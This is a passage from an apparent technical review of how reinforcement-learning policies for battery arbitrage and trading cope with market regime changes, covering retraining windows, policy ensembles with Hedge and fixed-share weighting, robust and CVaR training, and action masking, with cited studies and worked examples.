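Retraining refits the policy to more recent data. Developers often use a rolling window, which adds the newest days and drops the oldest. *Regularization for electricity price forecasting* (2024), for example, refits its models every day to the previous 728 days and notes that the best window length is disputed.

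A long window contains more data, but much of it may be out of date. Suppose the battery owner checks every evening whether the old cycle made money on average over the window, and stops using it if not. The table shows how long the owner takes to stop after profit falls from €24 to −€32. It also shows the chance that random variation would make the owner stop on any given evening in an unchanged market, again with a standard deviation of €40.

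| Window | Days until the owner stops | Chance of stopping by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 3 | 9% |
| 20 days | 9 | 0.4% |
| 100 days | 43 | Almost zero |
| All data, starting with 1,000 old days | 751 | Almost zero |

A training window shorter than a year also misses part of the seasonal cycle in electricity, so a policy retrained on the past 100 days enters summer without any summer data.

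Change-point tests can help choose which old data to keep. Nasiadka, Nitka and Weron (2022), in *Calibration window selection based on change-point detection for forecasting electricity prices*, split two years of German prices wherever their behaviour changed and kept only the periods that resembled the present. This reduced the typical forecast error from €7.73 to €7.60 per MWh, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Averaging forecasts calibrated on three short and three long windows of data reduced it to €7.10, and combining the two methods reduced it to €7.08. When the right window length is unknown, averaging over several may therefore help more than searching for the exact date of a change. The test period ended in 2020, before the energy crisis, so this result may not hold for larger changes.

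Frequent retraining does not prevent bad weeks. *When and How Should a Power Trader Engage in Arbitrage?* (Heiser, Kazempour and Pourahmadi, 2026) retrains a bidding method for a 7.2 MW wind farm every week, using the previous five months of data. The method sells more or less than the farm's forecast output a day ahead to profit from an expected difference between the day-ahead price and the later balancing price. Across 22 test weeks in western Denmark, it raised the average profit of a wind farm with a hydrogen plant by 7% compared with selling the forecast output, but lowered the average result in the worst 5% of hours by 19%.

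Gains were largest in weeks that resembled the training data and tended to vanish or turn into losses as the weeks differed more from that data. In one week with an unusually large difference, the method wiped out almost all the profit that a wind farm without a hydrogen plant would have made by selling its forecast. The owner could not have used Heiser and colleagues' measure of difference as a warning, because it includes that week's actual prices, which nobody knew when the bids were due.

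### Forgetting and exploring

An RL agent that keeps learning usually stores past experience and trains on random samples from it. After the environment changes, most of that experience is out of date. Yang tested three responses to two changes, doubled gravity and motors at half strength. The first agent kept training on all its data, the second discarded all but the latest 10,000 of about 150,000 stored steps, and the third kept its data but reset the part of its model that predicts movement.

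| Change | Period after the change | Kept everything | Discarded old data | Reset the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double gravity | First 30,000 steps | 268 | 323 | 171 |
| Double gravity | Next 60,000 steps | 256 | 459 | 441 |
| Weaker motors | First 30,000 steps | 172 | 278 | 183 |
| Weaker motors | Next 60,000 steps | 173 | 467 | 440 |

Discarding old data gave the highest reward in every row, though its lead over the reset agent in the later period was too small to be reliable. But old experience was still useful when gravity rose by only half. The agent that kept everything recovered to a reward of about 900, while the one that discarded its data reached about 716. These results come from one simulated task, with three runs per method that all started from the same trained agent.

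An agent also needs experience of actions it does not currently favour, but Hoque and colleagues point out that poor choices made while exploring cost money in a live market. If the battery tried the reverse cycle on one day in ten under the original prices, it would give up €57 each time, which averages €5.70 a day, or almost a quarter of its profit. The owner of a small battery can avoid this loss by using public prices to calculate what the reverse cycle would have earned.

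Some methods update a bidding policy after every market result instead of retraining it from scratch. *Feature-driven reinforcement learning for photovoltaic in continuous intraday trading* (2025) describes one with a regret guarantee that holds for any sequence of prices. But these methods typically assume that an agent can choose any action between two permitted ones, which rules out many yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to place an order.

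### Retraining in share trading

Wang and Zhang (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equity Trading*, compared retraining with a single training run for five RL algorithms trading 20 large American stocks. One version of each agent trained once on data from 2000 to 2018, then traded through 2019 and 2020. The other used forward retraining, which splits the test period into slices and retrains the agent before each one on all data up to that point.

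| Algorithm | Annual return, once / retrained | Sharpe ratio, once / retrained | Maximum drawdown, once / retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 20.5% / 29.8% | 0.82 / 0.99 | 31.1% / 33.5% |
| PPO | 27.9% / 32.2% | 1.09 / 1.30 | 25.3% / 22.8% |
| DDPG | 55.5% / 29.8% | 1.38 / 1.09 | 33.5% / 33.5% |
| TD3 | 42.0% / 41.9% | 1.37 / 1.27 | 25.2% / 28.7% |
| SAC | 39.0% / 40.4% | 1.33 / 1.28 | 24.2% / 23.2% |

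Retraining raised the return of three algorithms, but it improved the Sharpe ratio of only two and the drawdown of only two. Only PPO improved on all three measures. DDPG's return fell by almost half. Wang and Zhang suggest this happened because they had tuned DDPG's settings carefully for the single run and could not do so for every retraining, so automatic retraining can introduce errors of its own.

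The study is a weak test of whether retraining helps after a structural change. Because the training window kept growing, 2019 made up only a twentieth of the data available at the start of 2020, just before the COVID-19 crash. Wang and Zhang do not report how much results varied between training runs, so differences of a few percentage points may be due to chance. They also chose large companies that had survived the whole period, which inflates the returns of both versions.

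### Slow and sudden changes

Retraining works better for a slow rise in the renewable share than for a sudden rule change, because recent data stay roughly correct during a slow rise. Suppose the battery's daily profit falls by €0.20 each day, and the owner again stops when the 100-day average turns negative. The first loss comes on day 121, and the owner stops after day 170, having lost €255 over those 50 days. After the sudden fall to −€32 a day, an owner using the same rule stops after 43 days, having lost €1,376.

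A slow rise in solar capacity can change prices abruptly, because the merit order makes them fall in steps. Even data from the week before a drop would contain no sign of it for a retrained policy to learn from.

A rule change can make nearly all earlier data misleading at once. In March 2025, Denmark began activating some of its balancing reserves in a new way, and balancing prices in western Denmark became much more volatile. Heiser and colleagues used only data from April onwards. Because their method needs five months of data before its first bid, it could not have started trading under the new rules until September.

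Detection helps little when a change has a published start date, as with the German day-ahead market's move to 15-minute products or the new market design in Texas. Owners knew when the rules would change, but on the first day they had no prices from the new market to train their policies on.

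## Combining several policies

A battery owner who cannot yet train a policy on a new market's prices may already have one that suits those prices. Suppose the owner also keeps the reverse cycle ready, buying power at midday and selling it at night. The table shows each cycle's daily profit before and after midday power becomes cheaper than night power.

| Policy | Old prices | New prices |
|---|---|---|
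| Old cycle | €24 | −€32 |
| Reverse cycle | −€33 | €25 |

A gate that moved all the weight from one cycle to the other when prices changed could keep earning about €24 a day.

### The case for specialists

Chen and colleagues argue that a single fixed policy tends to overfit the conditions it was trained in, while a gate can shift weight between specialists without retraining them. Asadi and Safabakhsh make a similar case with five RL agents that trade shares, cryptocurrencies and currencies. In shares, the agent with the highest overall return was the best of the five in only 36% of weeks, so a gate that always picked the week's best agent would have earned more than any single agent.

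Combining policies helps only if they err at different times. If n policies have equally large errors with a pairwise correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average is √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n) times that of a single policy. For ten policies, this is 32% if their errors are independent and 95% if the correlation is 0.9. The combined COVID-19 forecast of the CDC, the US public health agency, had a relative error of 0.66, hardly better than the 0.67 of the best single model. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) attributes this largely to correlated errors.

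Policies trained on the same years of prices are likely to share mistakes too. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) found that how well a group of neural networks handled unfamiliar data depended strongly on how well it handled familiar data, and that one larger network could match the group.

Averaging is also no use when the specialists disagree completely. If one policy proposes buying 1 MWh and the other proposes selling 1 MWh, the average is to do nothing, so the gate has to choose well between them.

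### Why a fixed gate is still one policy

Suppose policy k proposes the action πₖ(s) in state s, and the gate gives it the weight wₖ(s). The system's action is

w₁(s)π₁(s) + w₂(s)π₂(s) + …

If neither the gate nor the policies change after training, the system always gives the same action in the same state, so it is one fixed policy, whether the gate blends the policies or picks one of them. Sutton, Singh and colleagues call the result a "flat policy" in *Improved Switching among Temporally Abstract Actions*.

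The limits on fixed policies therefore also apply to the combination. A fixed gate that has to choose a policy at noon cannot distinguish between two markets that differ only in their evening prices.

A gate can take each policy's recent profit as an input, which would reveal some changes that current prices do not. But training still determines how the gate responds to that input. If the reverse cycle lost €33 on every training day, selecting it never increased profit in training, and the gate may still not select it once it becomes profitable. Asadi and Safabakhsh warn that trained gates become unreliable in regimes absent from training and often favour unsuitable policies, causing large drawdowns.

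The owner also needs a suitable policy for the gate to choose. Training on the old prices would never have produced a policy that runs the reverse cycle, so that policy would have to come from a simulation, another market or a guess about the future.

### What separate training can add

A single policy that is flexible enough could do anything a fixed combination of policies does, so the combination can do better only if it is easier to train well.

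Sutton and colleagues give an example where dividing the task makes it manageable. A simulated plane has to observe as many sites as possible in changing weather and return before its fuel runs out. Planning every small movement involves about 24.3 billion combinations of state and action, too many for standard methods. Using ready-made controllers that each fly to one site reduces the number to 874,800, which allowed the researchers to solve the problem exactly.

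Using ready-made controllers can also reduce performance. In a simpler navigation task, the best route that followed each controller all the way to its landmark took 600 steps, compared with 425 for the best possible route. Letting the system abandon a controller as soon as another looked better shortened the 600-step route to 474. Sutton and colleagues prove that such switching never lowers the expected reward, but the proof requires correct values for the environment in which the system runs, and the old values may be wrong after a structural change.

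Splitting a task among several networks does not always help. In *Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution*, Ardaiz, Budati and Habibnia (2026) trained agents to sell a large bitcoin order within about 50 minutes. They repeated the training 100 times because results varied so much between runs. Using several networks did not significantly reduce the average cost compared with using one. With eight networks, the average cost in the worst 5% of sales rose by 0.115% of the starting price.

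Splitting did seem to prevent one failure. Eleven of the 100 single-network agents sold nothing until the simulation forced them to, while none of the systems with four or eight networks failed this way throughout the test. But single networks also stopped failing this way when Ardaiz and colleagues made them explore less as training progressed.

The study provides little evidence about well-chosen specialists, because its gate relied on data from the previous trading episode and the episodes came in random order. It also did not test a clearly new regime, since training and testing both used data from the same 12 days of January 2023.

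### Updating the weights with Hedge

A gate can also keep adjusting its weights while the policies themselves stay fixed. The best-known method is the Hedge algorithm, which Neuteboom (2020), in *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment*, describes for losses between 0 and 1. For a battery, 0 would be the best possible daily result and 1 the worst. If Lₖ is the total loss of policy k so far, its weight is proportional to

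e^(−ηLₖ)

Each policy's weight grows exponentially with its past gains, and the learning rate η sets how quickly. Each day, the algorithm picks one policy at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

Regret here means Hedge's expected total loss minus that of the best single policy in hindsight. To limit it, the proof tracks W, the sum of the weights before scaling them to add up to 1. With N policies, W starts at N. It can never be smaller than the best policy's own weight, but every loss Hedge expects to suffer pushes it down. Over T days, ln W falls by at least η times Hedge's total expected loss, minus η²T/8. Putting the two together shows that regret is at most

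(ln N)/η + ηT/8

The first term is the cost of not knowing at the start which policy is best, and a faster learning rate reduces it. The second is the cost of reacting to noise, and a faster rate increases it. Setting η to √(8 ln N / T) balances them and gives a limit of

√(T ln N / 2)

The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) first proves a looser version, with a limit twice as large.

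For 365 days and two policies, the limit is about 11 units of loss. The battery's daily results range from −€33 to €25, so one unit is €58. This makes the limit about €650 for the year. If the new prices applied from the first day, Hedge would give the reverse cycle 77% of the weight after 10 days and 97% after 30. On average, Hedge would earn about €340 less over the year than the reverse cycle alone.

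*On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) notes that this limit holds for every sequence of bounded losses and that no algorithm can improve on its rate of growth. Unlike any guarantee based on training data, the limit therefore holds however prices behave, even in a regime that nobody foresaw. But the owner has to know the range of possible results. If a single day could lose €500, one unit of loss would be €525 and the limit would rise to about €5,900.

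Hedge helps little if every policy fails. If night and midday prices both settled at €40, each cycle would lose €4 a day through energy losses, and Hedge would lose the same amount with no regret. Adding a third policy that leaves the battery idle would raise the limit on regret to about €820. Since idling earns nothing, Hedge's expected loss over a year would also be at most about €820, provided daily results stayed within the assumed range.

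### Following a best policy that changes

Hedge can also meet its guarantee and still perform badly. Suppose the battery runs for 100 days at the old prices and then 100 at the new ones. Using either cycle throughout would lose €800. Hedge, with the same learning rate, would lose about €830, so its regret would be only about €30. But switching cycles on day 101 would earn €4,900.

By day 100, Hedge has given the old cycle almost all the weight, and the two policies' weights become equal only after another 100 days of opposite results. Hedge's accumulated profit falls by about €2,900 during those 100 days.

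*Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019) describes a stricter measure, tracking regret, which compares an algorithm with the best sequence of policies that changes only a few times. Keeping this regret low is harder because, as *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share* (2010) explains, the algorithm has no advance information about when the changes will come or which policy will be best between them.

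The fixed share algorithm solves this by adding one step to Hedge. After each update, it takes a small share of every policy's weight and divides it equally among all the policies, so that none falls close to zero. With a share of 1% a day, the reverse cycle would keep about 4% of the weight during a long period of old prices. It would overtake the old cycle about three weeks after the change, and profit would fall by about €420 instead of €2,900. But while prices were stable, the owner would give up about €2.40 a day, a tenth of the old cycle's profit.

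If the best policy stays the same within each of S periods, the tracking regret of fixed share is at most of the order of √(S × T × log(NT/S)). This bound is useful when changes are rare. If the best policy changed every day, S would equal T and the bound would grow in proportion to T.

Neuteboom describes another approach, which starts copies of Hedge on different dates and uses a second algorithm to weight them. A copy that started after the change uses no prices from before it. Starting a copy every day would mean running 365 by the end of a year, but a schedule of overlapping periods needs only nine at a time.

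### Choosing an expert from similar episodes

Asadi and Safabakhsh built a gate that summarises the last 22 trading days, finds the three most similar periods in its records and retrieves how each of the five agents performed in the five days that followed. An LLM then uses these records to pick an agent. The table compares this method's total return with those of two simpler methods.

| Market | Best fixed agent | Best agent of the last five days | Similar episodes |
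|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 26% | 33% | 34% |
| Cryptocurrencies | 68% | 69% | 71% |
| Currencies | 3.2% | −0.4% | 4.3% |

Choosing the policy that performed best over the last five days did almost as well in stocks but lost money in currencies. Five days of results are very noisy, a problem that a slower learning rate addresses in Hedge.

Other results in the paper undermine the comparison with the best fixed agent. The five agents returned between 28.9% and 38.2% when run separately on stocks, so even the worst beat the supposed best fixed agent, and the best beat the gate. Asadi and Safabakhsh do not explain the mismatch. The choice of LLM also mattered a great deal. With two other models, the return on stocks fell to about 25%, lower than any of the agents achieved separately. Every figure comes from a single run.

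The paper also proves that adding a suitable specialist cannot make the system worse. The proof assumes that the system can estimate every agent's performance to within a known margin in every market state. This assumption is least plausible in a new regime, where even the three closest past periods may have little in common with the present. Asadi and Safabakhsh do not identify any such regime in their test data.

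### Rotating policies in a simulated market

A market maker continually offers to buy and to sell, and earns the difference between the two prices. Fernández Vicente (2025), in *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning*, trained four policies for this task in a simulated market, with zero, one, five and seven learning competitors. The number of competitors changed seven times during the test.

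The gate regularly tries each policy for 150 steps and records which one earned the most. It then divides the next 750 steps among the policies according to their records, with older results counting less. Each policy runs for one unbroken block.

| Method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Always using the right policy | 5,254 |
| Updated weights, four settings | 4,354 to 4,747 |
| Random weights, in blocks | 4,170 |
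| Best method of retraining one policy | 3,823 |
| Random policy at every step | 3,374 |
| Each policy alone | 1,531 to 3,267 |

Random weights gave most of the improvement that the best gate gave. The main baseline, the policy trained without competitors, earned 3,240. Random weights added 930 to this, and the best gate added 1,507. Fernández Vicente suggests that blocks let each policy carry out its plan. That would explain why blocks beat switching at every step, but not why random rotation beat each of the four policies running without interruption.

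Continually retraining one policy at the faster of two learning speeds reduced its reward to 1,923 because new data overwrote what it had learned earlier.

The test included no new regime, because Fernández Vicente had already trained a policy for every number of competitors in it. A market with three or ten competitors would have been more informative. In the PJM back-test, MARS-DA did encounter conditions absent from its training, but its gate was fixed.

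### Learning to bid for frequency reserves

European grid operators pay power plants, batteries and large consumers to stand ready to correct sudden imbalances within seconds. A daily auction sets the price of this reserve separately for six four-hour periods. *Learning to Bid in FCR Markets* (Potfer, Wan and Gruet, 2026) uses auction data from July 2020 to May 2024 to test two algorithms that learn what a supplier in France should bid.

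The supplier sees only the price and how much it sold, so it can't tell exactly what every other bid would have earned. EXP3, a relative of Hedge, compensates by scaling up the results of bids it rarely tries. The newer best-of-both-worlds algorithm also limits regret to the order of √T for any sequence of competing bids. If competitors' bids always come from the same distribution, its regret grows only with the logarithm of T. For about 1,400 auctions, √T is about 37 and the logarithm about 7, but regret also depends on constant factors.

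The newer algorithm had lower regret in periods with stable bidding, typically at night. Between 8am and 4pm, when bidding was less stable, EXP3 often did better. In many runs its regret was negative, meaning it beat the best fixed bid in hindsight. Potfer and colleagues attribute this to regime shifts, which the newer algorithm may follow less well because it is designed to exploit stability. They describe EXP3, the more cautious method, as potentially safer for such periods, although its results varied widely from run to run.

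Neither algorithm was trained before the first auction, so every regime in the data was new to them. The study is therefore better evidence for updating during use than the tests on shares and market making, but the algorithms weighed possible bids, not trained policies. Potfer and colleagues recommend choosing the algorithm separately for each four-hour period and revising the choice as the market becomes more or less stable. The supplier would then have to judge stability from past auctions, and that judgment could be wrong after a sudden change.

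## Training on wider or harsher conditions

Combining policies helps only if one of them suits the new conditions. A developer can try to produce such a policy in advance by training on conditions that are rare or absent in the historical data. Let J(π, P) be the expected total reward of policy π in environment P, where P gives the probability of each next state. Ordinary training maximises J for the single P that the historical data reflect.

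### Three training objectives

Randomised training, also known as domain randomisation, draws a new environment for each training episode from a distribution D. It looks for the policy with the best average result:

max over π of E[J(π, P)], with P drawn from D

For a battery, D could include past prices with altered midday levels and simulated prices for the energy mixes that planners expect in 2030 or 2035. The developer decides how often each appears.

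Robust RL replaces the distribution with a set U of environments and maximises the result in the worst of them:

max over π of min over P in U of J(π, P)

The developer does not have to say how likely each environment is, only which ones belong in the set.

CVaR training uses the conditional value at risk, the average outcome in the worst fraction α of cases. If G is the total reward of an episode, the objective is

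max over π of E[G, given that G is among the worst fraction α of outcomes]

With α = 5%, only the worst episode in twenty counts.

The table applies these objectives to a battery owner's choice among three policies. The full cycle buys at night and sells at midday every day. The checked cycle makes this trade only if it would have made money the day before, so it misses some good days but loses less when prices reverse. The figures are invented daily profits, and the percentages are shares of training episodes.

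| Policy | Prices unchanged (80%) | Smaller price gap (15%) | Prices reversed (5%) | Average | Average of worst 20% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cycle | €24 | €6 | −€32 | **€18.50** | −€3.50 | −€32 |
| Checked cycle | €16 | €4 | −€8 | €13.00 | **€1.00** | −€8 |
| Idle | €0 | €0 | €0 | €0 | €0 | **€0** |

Randomised training selects the full cycle, CVaR training selects the checked cycle, and robust RL leaves the battery idle. Randomised training would switch to the checked cycle only if prices were reversed in more than about 22% of episodes, with the additional reversed episodes replacing ones with unchanged prices.

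If the developer had not thought of reversed prices, all three methods would select the full cycle, because it earns the most in both remaining columns.

### Losses that the data lack

Averaging the worst 20% of outcomes amounts to multiplying the probability of bad outcomes by up to five. For the full cycle, the probability of reversed prices rises from 5% to 25% and that of the smaller gap from 15% to 75%, which gives the −€3.50 in the table. A probability of zero stays at zero, so CVaR training on historical data cannot account for a loss that never occurred in that data, whatever the value of α. The CVaR-trained policy in the PJM back-test had a 55.91% drawdown in the later period, although small profits inflated that percentage.

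Robust RL can have the same blind spot, depending on how the developer defines the set of environments. *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal, 2025) uses the set of all environments whose next-state probabilities are within a distance ε of the original ones. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of new to old probabilities. If 1% of days in the original environment have reversed prices and ε = 1, the worst environment in the set has them on about 36% of days, and the full cycle's average profit drops from €23.44 to about €4 a day.

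An algorithm can calculate the worst case without simulating a harsher environment. If V is the value of the next state and E₀ an average over the original environment, the lowest expected value in the set is

max over β > 0 of −β × ln E₀[exp(−V/β)] − β × ε

The exponential gives most of the weight to next states with low values. But the KL divergence is infinite if the new environment can produce a state that the original never does. If no training day had reversed prices, no environment in the set has them either, however large ε is.

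A developer with a simulator can instead define the set by market conditions, such as every solar capacity from 10 to 50 GW. This set can include prices that have not yet occurred. It still provides no guarantee at 60 GW, or at 40 GW if the bidding rules change.

The worst case can also be unrealistically bad. Satheesh and colleagues use a method that applies the worst next-state probabilities at every step, so a battery policy trained this way would prepare for an endless run of bad evenings.

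### Evidence from solar and pumped storage

Clouds can cut a solar plant's output within a minute, and some grid operators limit how fast a plant's delivered power may change. A battery can smooth the changes. Omidi, Mishra and Almassalkhi (2026), in *Battery Energy Storage Sizing in PV Ramp-Rate Smoothing*, trained policies to do this at three sites, with a limit of 10% of the plant's rated power per minute. Without a battery, output broke the limit in 4.2% of daylight minutes at site A (Vermont), 1.1% at site B (Alaska) and 5.1% at site C (Vermont).

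Each policy can choose only actions that respect the limit, so a poor policy needs a larger battery. The table shows the required energy capacity in hours of the plant's full output.

| Training site | Tested at A | Tested at B | Tested at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| B (calmest) | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| C (most variable) | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The policy from site C needed no more energy capacity at the calmer sites than the policies trained there. It needed slightly more peak power, 56% of the plant's rating at site A compared with 51% for the local policy. The policy from site B, one of the calmer sites, needed more than twice as much energy capacity at site C as the local policy. The amount of training data does not explain this difference, since both sites supplied a full year of data.

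The result supports training on variable conditions, but only for tasks where those conditions require more of the same skill. Smoothing a large change in output resembles smoothing a small one. But buying at midday is the opposite of selling at midday, so a battery policy trained on larger price swings would not learn to reverse its cycle. Harsher data can also make learning harder, which may be why the simulated gas plant's agents did worse after training with wind. The three sites also differ in location and equipment, so comparing them does not test a change over time.

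*Scheduling of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kwon and Kim, 2026) varied the schedules a policy had to carry out during training. In the simulated 100 MW plant, one agent commits to an hourly schedule a day ahead and another adjusts output every five minutes. The second agent will only ever receive schedules from the first. Park and colleagues compared training it on those schedules alone with training it on a mixture of those and seven synthetic types, such as random schedules and schedules that follow forecast prices.

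The agent trained on the mixture earned an average of $260 a day more than the first agent in a test with many types of schedule, and $261 a day more on the type the first agent was trained on. For comparison, the whole plant earned about $7,583 a day in a separate test. Varied training can therefore improve results in expected conditions too, perhaps because it stops an agent from relying on quirks of a narrow training set.

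The synthetic schedules varied, but Park and colleagues simulated the reservoir hour by hour as they built each one, so that the plant could deliver it. They generated all the prices artificially and used the same price model for training and testing, so the experiment does not show how the agent would cope with a new market.

### A market maker outside its training regimes

A market maker profits when buyers and sellers arrive in similar numbers. If buyers dominate for long, it keeps selling as the price rises and builds up a losing position. In *Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow*, Moret and Lillo (2026) trained one market-making agent in a simulated market where buyers placed half of all orders for immediate execution. They trained a second in a market where the buyers' share changed about every 60 such orders, each time to a random value between 20%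 and 80%.

With the first agent's profit in the balanced market set to 100, the first agent earned −39 in the changing market and the second earned 37. Different training conditions are only one possible reason for this gap. The second agent also trained for twice as many episodes, and it received an estimate of the current balance between buyers and sellers and a measure of which of its own offers was more likely to trade next.

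Moret and Lillo then tested the second agent outside its training regimes. When the typical length of a regime varied at random between 15 and 240 orders, average profit fell by 6.1%. When successive regimes also tended to favour the same side, it fell by 15.8%. The agent stayed profitable on average in both tests, but neither test included the harder case of a buyers' share outside the 20% to 80% range used in training, such as 90%.

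They also trained this agent further, more often choosing scenarios in which it had done badly. This approach lies between randomised training and robust RL, because hard scenarios get extra weight but no single one can dominate. Average profit rose by about 14% and 17% in the two tests, and results varied less. The gains were 9.4% and 7.0% when compared with the same amount of extra training on evenly chosen scenarios, so part of the improvement came from the extra training itself. The comparison used a single training run, and the test scenarios came from the same two families as the training scenarios.

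### Widening the set gradually

A wide set can stop an agent from learning much, because every action looks bad in the worst case. Satheesh and colleagues therefore start with a small ε and increase it during training. Their rule moves ε towards its target, but slows or reverses the increase when a slightly larger set would greatly reduce the policy's worst-case value.

They tested the method on simulated robots. The table shows the average reward of a one-legged hopping robot, trained with PPO, after random changes to its physical properties.

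| Training | Changes up to 10% | Changes up to 30% | Changes up to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,083 | 562 | 416 |
| Robust, wide set from the start | 529 | 394 | 267 |
| Robust, set widened at a steady rate | 894 | 585 | 413 |
| Robust, set widened according to progress | 1,280 | 654 | 474 |

Training on the wide set from the start gave worse results than ordinary training, even when the changes were large. This is partly because the test averages over random changes, while the method prepares for the worst ones. Widening the set according to progress gave the highest average in each column, but its 95% confidence intervals overlap with those of ordinary training. Satheesh and colleagues report an average gain of 24.1% across all their experiments.

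The ranking also depended on the learning algorithm. When the same robot learned with DDPG instead, training with the wide set beat ordinary training at every level of physical change, and varying the set's size at random during training did even better.

Under this rule, ε can settle below its target if robustness keeps reducing performance. The policy may then have trained for smaller changes than the developer planned for, so the developer should check the final value of ε.

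### What recent benchmarks found

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 60 tasks, mostly in robotics, in which researchers can disturb an agent's observations, its actions or the environment. Existing algorithms often did poorly even with one type of disturbance. Ordinary agents' performance fell fastest when the disturbances began only after training. One algorithm designed for safety did better when trained with disturbances than without them, much as the pumped-storage agent benefited from varied schedules.

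Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, compared 14 robust methods with six ordinary ones on control and robotics tasks. On a scale where 0 and 100 are fixed reference results for each task, the robust methods led by 10.3 points under the mildest changes. Under the strongest changes, when an owner would most need the protection, the lead shrank to 5.1 points and both groups scored much lower.

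Methods did not reliably work best on the type of change they were designed for. Methods that varied the simulator during training did well when the environment's behaviour changed. But when Chen and colleagues combined several changes, even the two strongest methods they tested fell below half their normal score. Such combinations can occur in electricity markets, where solar capacity, fuel prices and market rules can all change within a year.

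Robust methods that learned from a fixed dataset usually did little better than the ordinary algorithms they were based on, possibly because the datasets contained few examples of the test conditions. A developer with only historical records may therefore gain less from robust methods than one with a good simulator. These results come from robots, however, and may not carry over to energy markets.

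### The price of caution

In the first table, the checked cycle earns €8 a day less than the full cycle if prices stay unchanged and loses €24 a day less if they reverse. For an owner who will run one policy for a year and considers only these two futures, the checked cycle is better than the full cycle if the chance of a reversal is above 25%. Leaving the battery idle earns €24 a day less than the full cycle if prices stay unchanged and saves €32 a day if they reverse, so it beats the full cycle only if that chance is above about 43%. It beats both cycles only above about 67%.

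Caution is worth less to an owner who can detect the change quickly. The CUSUM test with a threshold of 400 took 9.3 days on average to detect that the full cycle had begun losing €32 a day. If the owner runs this test on the full cycle's calculated profit and stops trading at the alarm, the checked cycle saves about €223 per reversal. The checked cycle costs €8 a day, so it is worth using only if prices reverse at least once every four weeks or so. An owner whose cash would run out within days might still prefer the checked cycle.

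### Using planners' energy scenarios

Grid operators and governments publish scenarios of how much wind, solar, storage and conventional capacity a country might have in future. These scenarios rarely include the hourly prices needed to train a battery policy. A developer can estimate them by taking many years of recorded weather, scaling wind and solar output to the planned capacity, and calculating each price from the projected residual load and the merit order. Repeating this for several energy mixes, weather years and fuel prices produces the environments for randomised training or robust RL. The 2022 power network competition used a related kind of simulated data, though its agents did not trade.

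The calculation can be badly wrong if it leaves out other owners' reactions. The hypothetical merit-order market has 20 GW of plants at each of €40, €90 and €150 per MWh. If demand is 55 GW at both midday and evening, and solar supplies 40 GW at midday, the price is €40 at midday and €150 in the evening. Buying 1 MWh at midday and selling 0.9 MWh in the evening then earns €95.

If batteries are added that deliver 16 GW in the evening and draw about 18 GW for the same number of hours at midday, both prices become €90 and the same trade loses €9. A policy trained on the scenario without these batteries would learn to trade as much as possible, even though trading is unprofitable once they are added.

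Planners have also misjudged renewables by wide margins. The International Energy Agency's 1998 *World Energy Outlook* projected about 47 GW of wind capacity worldwide in 2020. The world reached that level around the end of 2004 and had more than 700 GW in 2020. For years, the agency's main scenarios showed annual solar installations levelling off while they actually kept growing. The agency presents its scenarios as consequences of stated assumptions, not as forecasts, but a developer who trains on only one of them treats it as a forecast.

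Using a planner's low and high scenarios as the limits of the training range may not be enough, because both can share a mistaken assumption. Comparing old scenarios with what later happened gives a better idea of how wide the range should be. Fuel prices need a wide range too, because the energy mix is only one source of change. Even a perfect projection of Germany's solar capacity would not have predicted the price surge of 2022.

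Omidi and colleagues, Park and colleagues, and Moret and Lillo tested other forms of variety, so their results do not show whether training on planners' scenarios would have prepared a policy for later prices. A developer could test this on past data by building scenarios only from plans published before 2020, training one policy on them and another on historical prices alone, and running both on the years since.

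## Limiting the policy and falling back on simpler rules

No training range covers every future, so an owner can also restrict what a policy may do in conditions it was not trained on. The owner can rule out certain actions, cap the money at risk, or switch to a simpler rule when the policy performs badly.

### Masks and projection

A mask removes infeasible actions before the policy chooses. In *Cost-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking and Projection for Battery Energy Storage*, a neural network scores each of the New York battery's 21 power levels, and levels with higher scores are more likely to be chosen. The mask sets the score of every infeasible level to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. Power may change by at most 20% of the maximum per hour, so if the battery is discharging at 30%, the policy can choose only levels from 10% to 50% for the next hour. The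 mask also keeps the charge level between 2% and 98%.

Projection replaces an infeasible action with the nearest feasible one after the policy has chosen. A request for full power in the same hour would become 50%. If a nearly empty battery cannot sell at full power, projection sells the little that remains, whereas with a mask the policy takes its next-best option, which may be to wait.

Chen, Kuo and Ou switched these layers off in turn for five trained policies. With the mask on, the projection layer had nothing to correct. Without the mask, an average of 2,080 infeasible requests per policy reached the projection layer in the first test period and 2,259 in the second, about a third of the 6,720 hourly decisions in each period. Projection corrected all of them, and profit fell only slightly. With both layers off, the battery broke the limit on power changes 28 times in the first period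 and 23 times in the second. The layers were switched off only during testing, so a policy trained without a mask might have learned to make fewer infeasible requests.

These limits stay correct when the renewable share rises because they describe the battery, not the market. For the same reason, they do not prevent financial loss. The limits still allow buying at night and selling at midday after midday prices collapse. In the New York test, the optimiser that ignored battery wear lost money while staying within the physical limits.

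The study's third layer did address profit, by steering the policy away from trades whose forecast margin looked too small to cover the cost of wear. In the spring period it changed 185 of 33,600 decisions, all of them to idling, and raised profit by about a tenth. But this layer relies on a price forecast and an assumed cost of wear, so a change in the market can make its corrections wrong.

### Position limits and stop-loss rules

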